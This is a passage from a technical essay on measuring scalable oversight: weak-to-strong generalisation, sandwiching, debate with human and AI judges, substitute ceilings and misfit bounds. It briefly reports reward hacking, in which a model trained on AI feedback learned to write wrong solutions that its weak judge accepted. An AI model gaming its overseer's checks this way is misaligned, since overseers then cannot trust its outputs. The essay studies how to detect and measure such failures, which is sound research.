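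The other difference is that the pretraining data already contained many of the answers. Simple science questions like those in SciQ appear all over the web, so the weak labels only had to elicit knowledge that people had expressed in the student's training data. A model may work out superhuman knowledge for itself rather than read it, which could make that knowledge harder to elicit. That difficulty would lower the gap-closed score only if it hurt the student more than the ceiling model. This seems likely, because thousands of correct labels might elicit knowledge that thousands of flawed ones would not.

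Burns and colleagues ran one experiment without this leak. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students did significantly better than AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't require answers in the pretraining data, at least for recognising objects in images. The experiment doesn't measure how much of an 80% PGR on language tasks comes from the leak. Because the size of both biases is unknown, nobody can correct the score for them.

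### Non-experts as supervisors

A weak model's mistakes may be unlike a person's, so an obvious alternative is to use people as the supervisors. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment for tasks on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to make the model perform the task reliably, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only judge the result at the end. The experiment is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability falls between that of the two groups. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training would have to get reliable medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a textbook.

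*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the full design as two loops. In the inner loop, the participants adjust the model until they are convinced it works. The experts then compare it with a model aligned under their own supervision, which serves as the ceiling. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the method and start again. They hope to find a method that participants can apply correctly on the first attempt, because the target setting would have no experts to catch a mistake.

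In their own, simpler experiment, participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not train it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other answered questions from the QuALITY benchmark about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

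| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

If the participants alone are the floor, the gap-closed scores are 0.55 for MMLU and 0.63 for QuALITY. If the model alone is the floor, they fall to 0.40 and 0.37. The lower scores are closer to the alignment question because they measure how much human supervision added to what the model could already do, whereas the higher scores measure how much the assistant helped people.

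Both ceilings are weakly supported, since Bowman and colleagues did not give either test to experts themselves. The MMLU ceiling is a guess at what a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY ceiling comes from people who had no time limit. With the participants as the floor, an MMLU ceiling of 85% would raise the score to 0.65, and a ceiling of 95% would lower it to 0.48.

The floor also depends on which participants are counted. The results leave out one of the five members of each group. Working alone, the excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, far above the other four in each group and above the model. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, which is a reason to exclude them. Including them would have raised the floors to about 63% and 57%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to observe cases where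 the assistant fails to help.

The participants saw the correct answer after every question, which is the biggest departure from the target setting. They could therefore learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. This seems to have helped their accuracy very little, as they improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it also meant they didn't have to decide when a method was good enough to trust, which their overconfidence suggests they would have found difficult. When the group's combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

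*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment in this style, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It tested a system that helps non-experts specify a website by asking them a series of small, easy questions. A model played most of the users, and another model checked the finished document against a known list of requirements. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requirements met rose from 35.9% after ordinary conversation to 55.4% with the system. The paper describes this as a 54% improvement, which is correct relative to the starting point, but the system closed 30% of the gap to a perfect document. The main results include no document written under expert supervision, so they don't show how much of the gap to expert performance the system closed.

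### Human judges and debate

Debate is one of the methods that sandwiching was meant to test. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can still recognise it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger studies with human judges, with 507 people recruited across five experiments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. In the basic experiment, the judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy hardly changed in a comparison condition called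 consultancy, where a single model argued for an assigned answer that might be wrong.

The study has no expert score, but debate closed 28% of the gap if a perfect score is used as the ceiling. That figure depends on the mix of judges. The researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. A different mix would have changed the floor, and probably the 28% figure, even if debate's effect on each kind of judge had stayed the same.

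The study also gives evidence on whether weak models are good substitutes for weak human supervisors. Given the same kind of debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models knew more than the participants to begin with, which complicates the comparison with people. When the researchers instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs, so that they started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost between one and two. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after debate. The corresponding human judges reached 70.1%, so using those models in place of people would have overestimated the result by more than eight points.

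Debate also looks better when compared with a poor alternative. Many studies compare it with a consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a harder comparison, in which people consulted a capable model that could argue for the answer it judged correct. None of the oversight methods tested gave people an overall advantage over consulting the model this way. If consulting the model already brings people close to its own accuracy, a new method has to correct the model's mistakes to add anything.

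AI assistance also seems to help human judges least when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions. One form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. The average gain therefore depends on how often the AI is right, and the researchers could separate the two groups only because they had the answer key.

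*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete recent set of reference points. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training from AI feedback, the judge read each solution and rewarded those it judged correct. In debate training, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided. For the ceiling, an automatic checker with the correct answers replaced the judge.

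Peak accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary AI feedback, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer checker, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two. Because the gap is only 4.7 points, a one-point error in the debate result would change that figure by about 21 percentage points. This calculation also uses a competing training method as the floor, whereas weak-to-strong experiments use the weak supervisor's own accuracy. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems when it attempted them itself. With that as the floor, ordinary AI feedback closes 56% of the gap and debate closes 76%.

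Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers out of both debate training and ordinary AI feedback, but needed them to find each method's peak accuracy. Comparing the methods at their peaks probably made debate look less useful than it would be in practice. Under ordinary AI feedback, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Someone without the correct answers could easily train past the peak under ordinary feedback. If accuracy under ordinary feedback had slipped to 70%, for example, debate would have closed 64% of the gap. The researchers consider debate's stability more important than the two-point difference between the peaks.

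### Whether the scores carry over

There are good reasons to take such experiments seriously. The supervisor lacks the answers, and if the researchers have been careful, the method never uses them. People could therefore apply the same method to a superhuman task, although they could not compute the score without the correct answers.

Poor results are easier to generalize to superhuman tasks than good ones. If both differences described by Burns and colleagues favour the method in the experiment, a method that does badly there would probably do no better on a superhuman task. They reason this way about plain training on human labels, which they expect to be insufficient for superhuman models.

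Good results could also be strong evidence as part of a long record. Suppose that teams of non-experts had declared a model trustworthy on 200 different tasks, each time before the experts gave their verdict, and had been right 190 times. That record would test both the method and the teams' ability to tell when it had worked. In the target setting, people would have only that ability to rely on. Bowman and colleagues want sandwiching to achieve roughly this, but their first experiment could not contribute to such a record because it showed the answer after every question.

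The trouble is that all 200 tasks would have answer keys. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) concedes that methods which do well in its experiments may do so only where ground truth is available. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that the problem follows from the definition. People need these methods for tasks they struggle to evaluate, and for the same reason they struggle to verify that a method has worked. In symbols,

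$$\text{score in the target setting} = \text{score in the experiment} + \text{change on transfer}$$

The experiments measure only the first term on the right, sometimes very precisely. Adding another thousand tasks with answer keys would make that estimate more precise, but the second term would still be unknown.

There is also reason to worry that the second term is negative. Tasks have answer keys because experts can agree on the answers, and experts usually agree when they can explain their reasons to each other. A debater can use those same reasons to persuade a judge, and they probably appeared in a pretrained model's training data. The features that make the experiment possible may therefore also make the method succeed.

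Results on tasks with answer keys give some idea of how much the score could change. The confidence method raised PGR by more than 50 points in one of Burns and colleagues' settings but lowered it by about 15 on BoolQ, one of the datasets they used. Moving to a superhuman task is a bigger step than moving between two sets of yes-or-no questions, so it would be optimistic to expect the score to change less.

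Understanding why a method works can narrow the uncertainty, but applying that explanation may itself require the correct answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles. A critic helped the judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones in three pairs and made no difference in two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Researchers can read the transcripts to see whether a judge checks claims, but they need correct answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat it as a hypothesis that their explanation extends to tasks without automatic checks.

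Researchers can still score smaller transfers. Burns and colleagues did this with the model and tasks they had held back during development. Others could go further by developing a method on easy problems, recording the gap-closed score they expect on much harder ones, and only then checking the correct answers. The difference between the expected and actual scores would measure the unexpected change on transfer. A series of such forecasts on increasingly hard problems would show whether the errors grow with difficulty, although the final step to problems that no expert can mark would still be an extrapolation.

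## Experiments that test substitutes for the ceiling

When researchers have the correct answers, they can measure both a substitute ceiling and the ceiling it replaces. The difference is the error that someone without the answers would have made unknowingly. As shown earlier, a substitute that is too low inflates the gap-closed score, and one that is too high deflates it. Few studies set out to compare the two ceilings, but several report the accuracies needed to do so.

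### The strong model trained on correct answers

The usual ceiling is itself a substitute. Burns and colleagues wanted it to represent all the knowledge in the strong model, but a supervisor may also have knowledge that the strong model lacks. If the student can learn it from the weak labels, the usual ceiling is too low.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, estimated how much too low the ceiling is. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, for 12 pairs in total. They trained each pair on 15 of the original yes-or-no language tasks, using the confidence method, and averaged the results.

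| | Accuracy | Lead over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 75.1% | 0 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 points |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | 7.4 points |
| Strong model trained on correct answers | 86.3% | 11.2 points |
| That model and the supervisor combined | 89.2% | 14.1 points |

With the usual ceiling, these averages give a gap-closed score of (7.4 − 4.1)/(11.2 − 4.1), or about 0.46. With the higher ceiling in the last row, the score is 3.3/10.0 = 0.33.

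To test whether students learn from knowledge that only the supervisor has, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by which models had answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, and must have drawn on its own abilities to do so. Where the ceiling model was wrong and the supervisor right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Students also gained more on tasks where their errors had less in common with the supervisor's, as one would expect if supervisors pass on knowledge that students lack. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

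Some of the 42.2% may be due to chance. Two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes, so a second model trained on correct answers would also get some of these questions right. That model's accuracy on them would be the proper baseline for the 42.2%.

The higher ceiling, 89.2%, may also overstate what a student can achieve. It counts a question as solved if either the ceiling model or the supervisor answers it correctly. On a yes-or-no task, that includes every question on which they disagree, so a student choosing between their answers could reach 89.2% only by choosing correctly every time. A better training method might never get near that. Replacing the supervisor with random guessing would raise the ceiling to about 93%, because the guesses would be right on about half of the 13.7% of questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. If the attainable ceiling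 lies between the lower and higher ceilings, the score lies between 0.33 and 0.46.

### Scores above 1

A student sometimes beats the ceiling model. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report several such cases on maths problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* They used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to supervise one with 70 billion. The supervisor wrote ten solutions to each training problem, and the researchers kept a problem only if one answer came up often enough. They trained the large model on the kept problems, then had it answer the discarded ones. They added its most consistent answers to the training set and trained a fresh copy of the large model on the enlarged set.

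On GSM8K, the supervisor scored 74.8%, the ceiling model 80.36% and the final student 81.50%. The PGR is therefore 6.70/5.56, or about 1.2. Plain training on all of the supervisor's solutions had reached only 75.2%, a PGR of 0.07.

The student answered about 15 more of the 1,319 test questions correctly than the ceiling model did. Chance could explain this, because an accuracy near 80% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.1 points, roughly the size of the student's lead.

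Shi and colleagues checked for this problem on MATH, a harder benchmark, with a different family of models. They scored 13 versions of the method on 500 test questions and again on 5,000. Seven versions had a PGR above 1 on the small test, but only three did on the large one. One version fell from 1.20 to 0.99 because its 1.6-point lead over the ceiling model became a 0.16-point deficit. The highest PGR on the large test was 1.11, so sampling error probably explains much, but not necessarily all, of the excess.

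A difference in training could explain the rest. The student benefited from repeated sampling, filtering and a second round of training, while the ceiling model had ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. The same methods might have raised the ceiling too. The form of the training text also matters a great deal in mathematics. When the researchers trained on final answers without any reasoning, the GSM8K ceiling fell from 80.36% to 30.93%, although the answers were still correct. The student might therefore learn more from well-chosen solutions by a weaker model than from the reference solutions.

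Some scores above 1 are even less informative because the floor and ceiling are almost equal. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, one student trained with ANCHOR, a method that penalises drift from the pretrained model's internal representations, beat its supervisor by 2.21 points and had a PGR of about 27. The floor and ceiling were therefore only about 0.08 points apart, which is one question in a test set of 1,222. The confidence method had a PGR above 15 on the same task. The study includes PGR for comparison with earlier work but bases its own measures on differences in accuracy, which are not divided by the gap between floor and ceiling.

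A PGR above 1 therefore means only that one combination of labels and training did better than one ceiling model on one set of questions. It is not evidence that weak labels are better than correct ones, or that the student has become superhuman. Readers need the three accuracies and the number of test questions to judge whether the lead is real.

### A ceiling from easier problems

If people can't supply enough correct answers to hard problems, they can train the strong model on easier ones and use that as the ceiling. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They call their measure supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

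$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are one model's accuracies on the same hard test questions when it is given correct answers to easy problems ("Easy"), correct answers to hard problems ("Hard") or no correct answers ("Unsupervised"). SGR is a gap-closed score in which the easy-trained model is the method, the hard-trained model is the ceiling and the untrained model is the floor.

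Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as the floor because, in their experiments, it could do much better than a trained weak model. But in Goel and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor was 4.1 points more accurate than the untrained student. Using the untrained student as the floor would have raised their score from 0.46 to 7.4/11.2 = 0.66. SGR and PGR values are therefore not directly comparable.

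The test questions covered science at school and college level, general-knowledge trivia and school mathematics. The researchers separated easy from hard in seven ways, including school grade, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the question. Most of the main results come from Llama 2 70B, prompted with about ten solved examples. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On two of the four datasets, easy examples worked as well as hard ones.

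If the untrained model is the floor, replacing the true ceiling with the easy-trained model divides the gap-closed score by SGR. A true score of 0.6 would become 0.86 at an SGR of 70% and stay at 0.6 at an SGR of 100%.

The error can be larger when the floor is a supervisor that does better than the untrained model. If the untrained strong model in the running example were right 50% of the time, an SGR of 70% would put the easy-trained model at 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 71%. The student's 72% would exceed this stand-in ceiling, and its score would be 12/11 = 1.09, although it had closed only 0.6 of the true gap.

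The loss also grows as the training problems get easier. On college-level science and mathematics questions, SGR was close to 100% with high-school training examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. At 57%, a true score of 0.6 would appear as 1.05. The high-school and eighth-grade examples came from different datasets, so difficulty may not explain all of the first drop. The second drop doesn't have this problem, because the eighth-grade and third-grade examples came from the same dataset.

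With more training data, the hard-trained models might also have been more capable. Correct answers to hard questions were scarce, and the researchers needed most of them for testing, so even their fine-tuning experiments generally used only 160 training examples. A ceiling model in a weak-to-strong experiment typically learns from thousands. If extra hard examples would have helped more than extra easy ones, a fully trained ceiling would lower SGR.

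Noisy labels have the opposite effect. Hase and colleagues corrupted the training labels, assuming that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, the model trained on easy questions did better on the hard test than the one trained on hard questions. This makes a substitute trained on easy questions more attractive in fields where experts often make mistakes. It could even score higher than a ceiling trained on the experts' answers to the hard questions.

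When the labels are clean, the easy-trained model probably sets the ceiling too low, so the reported score is best read as an upper estimate. Calculating an exact score would require the SGR for the target setting, which nobody can measure without correct answers to the hard problems. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of effort produces reliable labels.

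### A ceiling from another domain

Problems with known answers can differ from the target task in subject and style as well as difficulty. Reward models provide a good test of this because many datasets record which of two replies people preferred, and each was collected in its own way. As already noted, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* compares ceilings trained on correct labels from the test domain (the target) with ceilings trained on correct labels from the students' own domain (the source). It splits the student's shortfall into two parts:

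$$\underbrace{A_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{student}}}_{\text{total shortfall}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{source}})}_{\text{change of domain}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{source}} - A_{\text{student}})}_{\text{weak labels}}$$

Each *A* is an accuracy on the target test set. *A*<sub>target</sub> and *A*<sub>source</sub> are the accuracies of strong models trained on correct labels from the target and source domains, and *A*<sub>student</sub> is the accuracy of the student trained on weak labels from the source. The change of domain accounts for the 5.22 points mentioned earlier. Weak labels lower accuracy by another 1.15 points with plain training, 1.05 with the confidence method, and 0.23 with ANCHOR.

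Some individual errors are much larger than the averages. In one case, the researchers trained Llama models on the HelpSteer3 dataset and tested them on the Anthropic Helpful dataset.

| Llama models on Anthropic Helpful | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 52.96% |
| Student trained with ANCHOR | 61.15% |
| Ceiling trained on correct source labels | 60.98% |
| Ceiling trained on correct target labels | 72.64% |

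The student's score is 8.19/8.02 = 1.02 against the source ceiling, which suggests that the student has nothing left to gain. Its score against the target ceiling is only 8.19/19.68 = 0.42. The change of domain contributes 11.66 points to the total shortfall of 11.49, and the weak labels contribute −0.17.

The source ceiling can be lower than the floor. When the researchers repeated this transfer with Qwen models, the supervisor scored 59.43% on the target test and the source ceiling was 58.40%. A student trained with SEAM, another weak-label method, reached 67.63%. Its gap-closed score is 0.69 against the target ceiling of 71.31%, but about −8 against the source ceiling.

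The three helpfulness datasets and two model families give 12 such transfers. The source ceiling was too low in all of them, by 2.2 to 13.9 points and by 8.4 on average. Since the average over all 24 transfers is 5.22 points, the average for the harmlessness datasets must be about 2.0. A researcher could therefore expect a source ceiling to be too low, but couldn't correct it by adding a fixed number of points.

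It is also debatable how much of the 5.22 points is a real loss of judgement. The datasets differ in both their judges and their prompts. Human annotators compared the replies in Anthropic Helpful, for instance, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's evaluations. HelpSteer3 prompts are more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful. A model trained on the target labels can learn the habits of whoever produced them, which raises its accuracy on that test without necessarily making it better at recognising good replies. The study varies all these factors together, so it can't separate differences in taste from differences in quality.

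The part of the shortfall due to weak labels is easier to interpret because both models in that comparison learn from the same domain. It measures how much accuracy the student would have gained from correct labels in the domain where they exist, which is narrower than what the gap-closed score measures.

### A judge model in place of the answer key

Unlike a stand-in ceiling, a judge model changes how all three models are marked. The earlier algebra showed that this does no harm as long as the judge is equally reliable on all three.

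Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on answers from 39 models. They asked every model the same 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard problems in 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once in open-ended form. They used an answer key to measure each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The judges decided whether the open-ended answers were right without seeing a reference solution.

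The researchers then measured how far each judge and model resembled each other. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure counts only the agreement beyond what independent errors would produce:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The supervisor and student in the running example agree on 72% of the questions, compared with the 54.4% expected if their errors were independent, so their similarity is 0.176/0.456, or about 0.39. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version of the measure also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

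Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between mark and similarity averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes higher marks, because the researchers didn't vary a model's similarity to a judge while keeping its ability fixed.

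In one example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If the small Qwen model were the floor and the Llama model the method, a 10-point gain on multiple choice would look like a 4-point loss under the judge. Some of this 14-point difference may come from the change of format, because models can be better at choosing an answer than at producing one.

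Whether a judge's error raises or lowers a gap-closed score depends on which models resemble the judge. The student and the ceiling model usually start from the same pretrained model, so a judge that overrates one may well overrate the other. In the running example, overrating both by five points would raise the score from 0.60 to 17/25 = 0.68, while overrating only the supervisor by five points would lower it to 7/15 = 0.47.

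Choosing a judge from a third family would avoid the most obvious favouritism, but models from different families also make similar errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of roughly equal ability from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued since 2025, independent judges will be hardest to find for the most capable models.

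### Expert answer keys that the model surpasses

An expert answer key can fail when the model becomes better than the experts, though it seems safer than a judge model. This happened in the theoretical physics test by Chandra and colleagues, where GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed mistakes in the specialists' solutions. If the experts serve as the ceiling, such mistakes make the gap-closed score too low.

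The experts found their mistakes because a strong model disagreed with them. This method is useful, but it has the bias already noted in the physics audit, and it misses any mistake that the model and the answer key share. Such mistakes are possible here because some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

Ambiguous questions cause a similar difficulty. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their 50 problems did not fully specify which conventions to use. They now accept an answer in any of the conventions that the models chose. This is fair to the models, but the answer key now depends partly on the answers it is used to grade.

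These problems can be common. Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks and classified 308 apparent errors or defects. Only 19 were mistakes by the model. In 194 cases, the question or the reference answer was wrong, and in the other 95, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for the tension in a rope because the model had written it as *P*/(3√6) and the key as √6*P*/18, which are equal.

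The results for CMT-Benchmark suggest that such faults affect some models more than others, which could distort a gap-closed score. These results are the most useful for this purpose because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions, not just those that a model had failed, and used the same grading procedure before and after the repairs. In the table, the weakest model serves as the floor and GPT-5.6-Sol as the ceiling. None of the models is an alignment method, but the score is calculated the same way.

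| | Original benchmark | Repaired benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (floor) | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.0% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (ceiling) | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| **Gap-closed score of GLM-5.3-Flash** | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| **Gap-closed score of Kimi K3** | 1.01 | 0.91 |

The repairs raised every model's accuracy, but the floor rose by 27 points and GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy by only 16, so GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell by almost two-thirds. Kimi K3, which had seemed to match the ceiling, now falls slightly short of it. With only 50 questions, chance could account for some of these changes. The repairs also added missing assumptions to some questions, so the models took a slightly different test, graded with a better answer key. Even so, a research team with only the original benchmark would have had no reason to doubt the 0.52.

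The table below shows what each substitute can support. The first four replace the ceiling and assume the test was marked correctly, while the last two replace or supply the answer key.

| Substitute | Likely direction of error | Safe conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model trained on correct answers | Score too high if better training, or the supervisor's own knowledge, could raise the ceiling | Whether the student did better or worse than this particular model |
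| The same model combined with the supervisor | Score probably too low, because no student can always tell which of the two is right | A cautious estimate of how much of the gap the student closed |
| Strong model trained on easier problems | Score usually too high, especially when the problems are much easier; noisy hard labels can reverse this | An upper estimate of the score, if the easy labels are clean |
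| Strong model trained in another domain | Score usually too high, but negative if the stand-in falls below the floor | How much accuracy weak labels cost compared with correct labels from the same domain |
| Judge model | Either direction, depending on which model's mistakes resemble the judge's | How the judge rates the answers, but not which model is more accurate |
| Expert answer key | Too low if the model surpasses experts who serve as the ceiling; either direction with a trained ceiling | How often the model agrees with the experts, and which answers they should recheck |

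## Measurements that use no labels

Several methods try to gauge models' accuracy from their answers, without an answer key. As shown earlier, opposite keys can fit the same answers, so each method has to add an assumption. A gap-closed score needs the gain, the floor and the ceiling, and even with its assumption, each method supplies at most part of this.

### Misfit as a lower bound on the gain

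Burns and colleagues found that students often improved more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks whose answers are numbers, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is. They measure a model's error by its average squared difference from the correct answers. Misfit is the student's average squared difference from the supervisor's labels, which anyone can calculate. Under certain conditions,

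$$\text{supervisor's error} - \text{student's error} \ge \text{misfit}$$

Suppose the correct answer to two questions is 10, and the student is so simple that it can only give the same answer to both. The supervisor answers 11 and 13. The student fits these labels best by answering 12 both times. The supervisor's error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the student's is 4 and the misfit is 1, so the gain, 5 − 4 = 1, equals the misfit. The student has copied the part of the supervisor's error that it could express, which is answering two too high on average, but not the difference between the supervisor's two answers.

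The proof treats functions as points in a space. Let *t* be the function that gives the true answers, *w* the one that gives the supervisor's answers and *s* the one that gives the student's. Let *d*(*f*, *g*) be the average squared difference between the outputs of *f* and *g*, and let *V* be the set of all functions the student could have learned. Training produces the member of *V* closest to *w*, so *s* is the projection of *w* onto *V*.

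Suppose that *V* contains the truth *t* and is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in *V* is also in *V*. Every point on the straight line from *s* to *t* then belongs to *V*, and none is closer to *w* than *s* is. The angle at *s* between the directions to *t* and *w* is therefore at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step from *s* towards *t* would end closer to *w*. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, with equality at 90 degrees (Pythagoras' theorem).

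In symbols, moving a small fraction λ of the way from *s* to *t* cannot reduce the distance to *w*, so

$$\lambda^2\, d(s,t) + 2\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)] \ge 0$$

Dividing by λ and letting it shrink to zero shows that the expectation cannot be negative. Expanding the supervisor's error gives

$$d(w,t) = d(s,t) + d(s,w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)]$$

and dropping the last term leaves the theorem. The theorem allows the supervisor to be any function at all. It does require the student to fit the supervisor's labels as closely as *V* allows, over the whole distribution of questions and not only a training sample.

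Because *V* contains the truth, a strong model trained on enough correct labels would make no errors. The theorem therefore assumes a ceiling with zero error, and

$$\text{gap-closed score} = \frac{\text{supervisor's error} - \text{student's error}}{\text{supervisor's error}} \ge \frac{\text{misfit}}{\text{supervisor's error}}$$

If the misfit is 0.10, the student closed at least a third of the gap when the supervisor's error is 0.30, and at least 83% when it is 0.12. But measuring the supervisor's error, which is the floor, requires the correct answers. Without them, the theorem implies only that this error is at least as large as the misfit. If all answers lie between 0 and 1, the error also can't exceed 1, so the guaranteed share could be anything from 10% to 100%.

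### Where misfit overstates the gain

The error can rise when the conditions are not met. Suppose the correct answers to the two questions are 8 and 12 and the supervisor gets both right. The student can still give only one number, so it answers 10 twice and gets both wrong. The misfit is 4, but the error rises from 0 to 4 instead of falling by 4, because the truth now lies outside *V*.

Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations. When a two-layer network learned from an eight-layer one, the misfit closely matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain, so someone who had only the misfit could not have told a gain from a loss. The eight-layer network was not always the stronger one. When pretraining data was scarce (five tasks with 250 examples each, instead of ten with 2,000), it learned worse internal features than the two-layer network and became the weaker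 of the two.

Even a small departure from the conditions can remove the guarantee. In a more general theorem, Charikar and colleagues allow the best function in *V* to have some error ε. Their proof then reduces the guaranteed gain by at least 2ε + 2√(εs), where s is the supervisor's error. If ε is 0.01 and s is 0.30, this reduction is about 0.13, which is more than the misfit of 0.10. The theorem would then guarantee no gain for the student, even though a ceiling model with an error of 0.01 would be excellent by most standards.

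In the simulations where the larger network was actually stronger, gain and misfit were almost equal. The researchers trained only the last linear layer of each student, so the angle in the proof is exactly 90 degrees whenever *V* contains the truth. They also tested real data, including essay scores, French reviews of public services and three sets of molecular properties. The gain again tended to rise with the misfit, but the bound did not hold in the molecular experiments. Each row below uses the supervisor for which the theorem predicted the most accurate student.

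| Molecular dataset | Promised upper limit on the student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Lipop (solubility in fat) | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | −0.89 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving in water) | −0.16 | 5.00 |

The limit is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. A negative limit means that the misfit was larger than the supervisor's error, and the formula would have guaranteed a gap-closed score above 1. No student can meet a negative limit, because a squared error can't be negative. The student's average error exceeded the limit for all 24 combinations of supervisor and dataset. The limit was more useful for choosing among students, since the student with the lowest limit was also the most accurate on two of the three datasets, but that choice still requires the supervisor's true error.

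Most weak-to-strong experiments use questions with a fixed set of answers, which the original theorem does not cover. In the running example, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 makes squared error equal to the error rate. The supervisor's error is then 0.40, and the misfit is the disagreement rate, 0.28. The formula would give a score of at least 0.28/0.40 = 0.70 against a perfect ceiling, but the true score is 0.30. The formula fails because the student cannot answer with the average of "yes" and "no", so the student's possible functions do not form a convex set.

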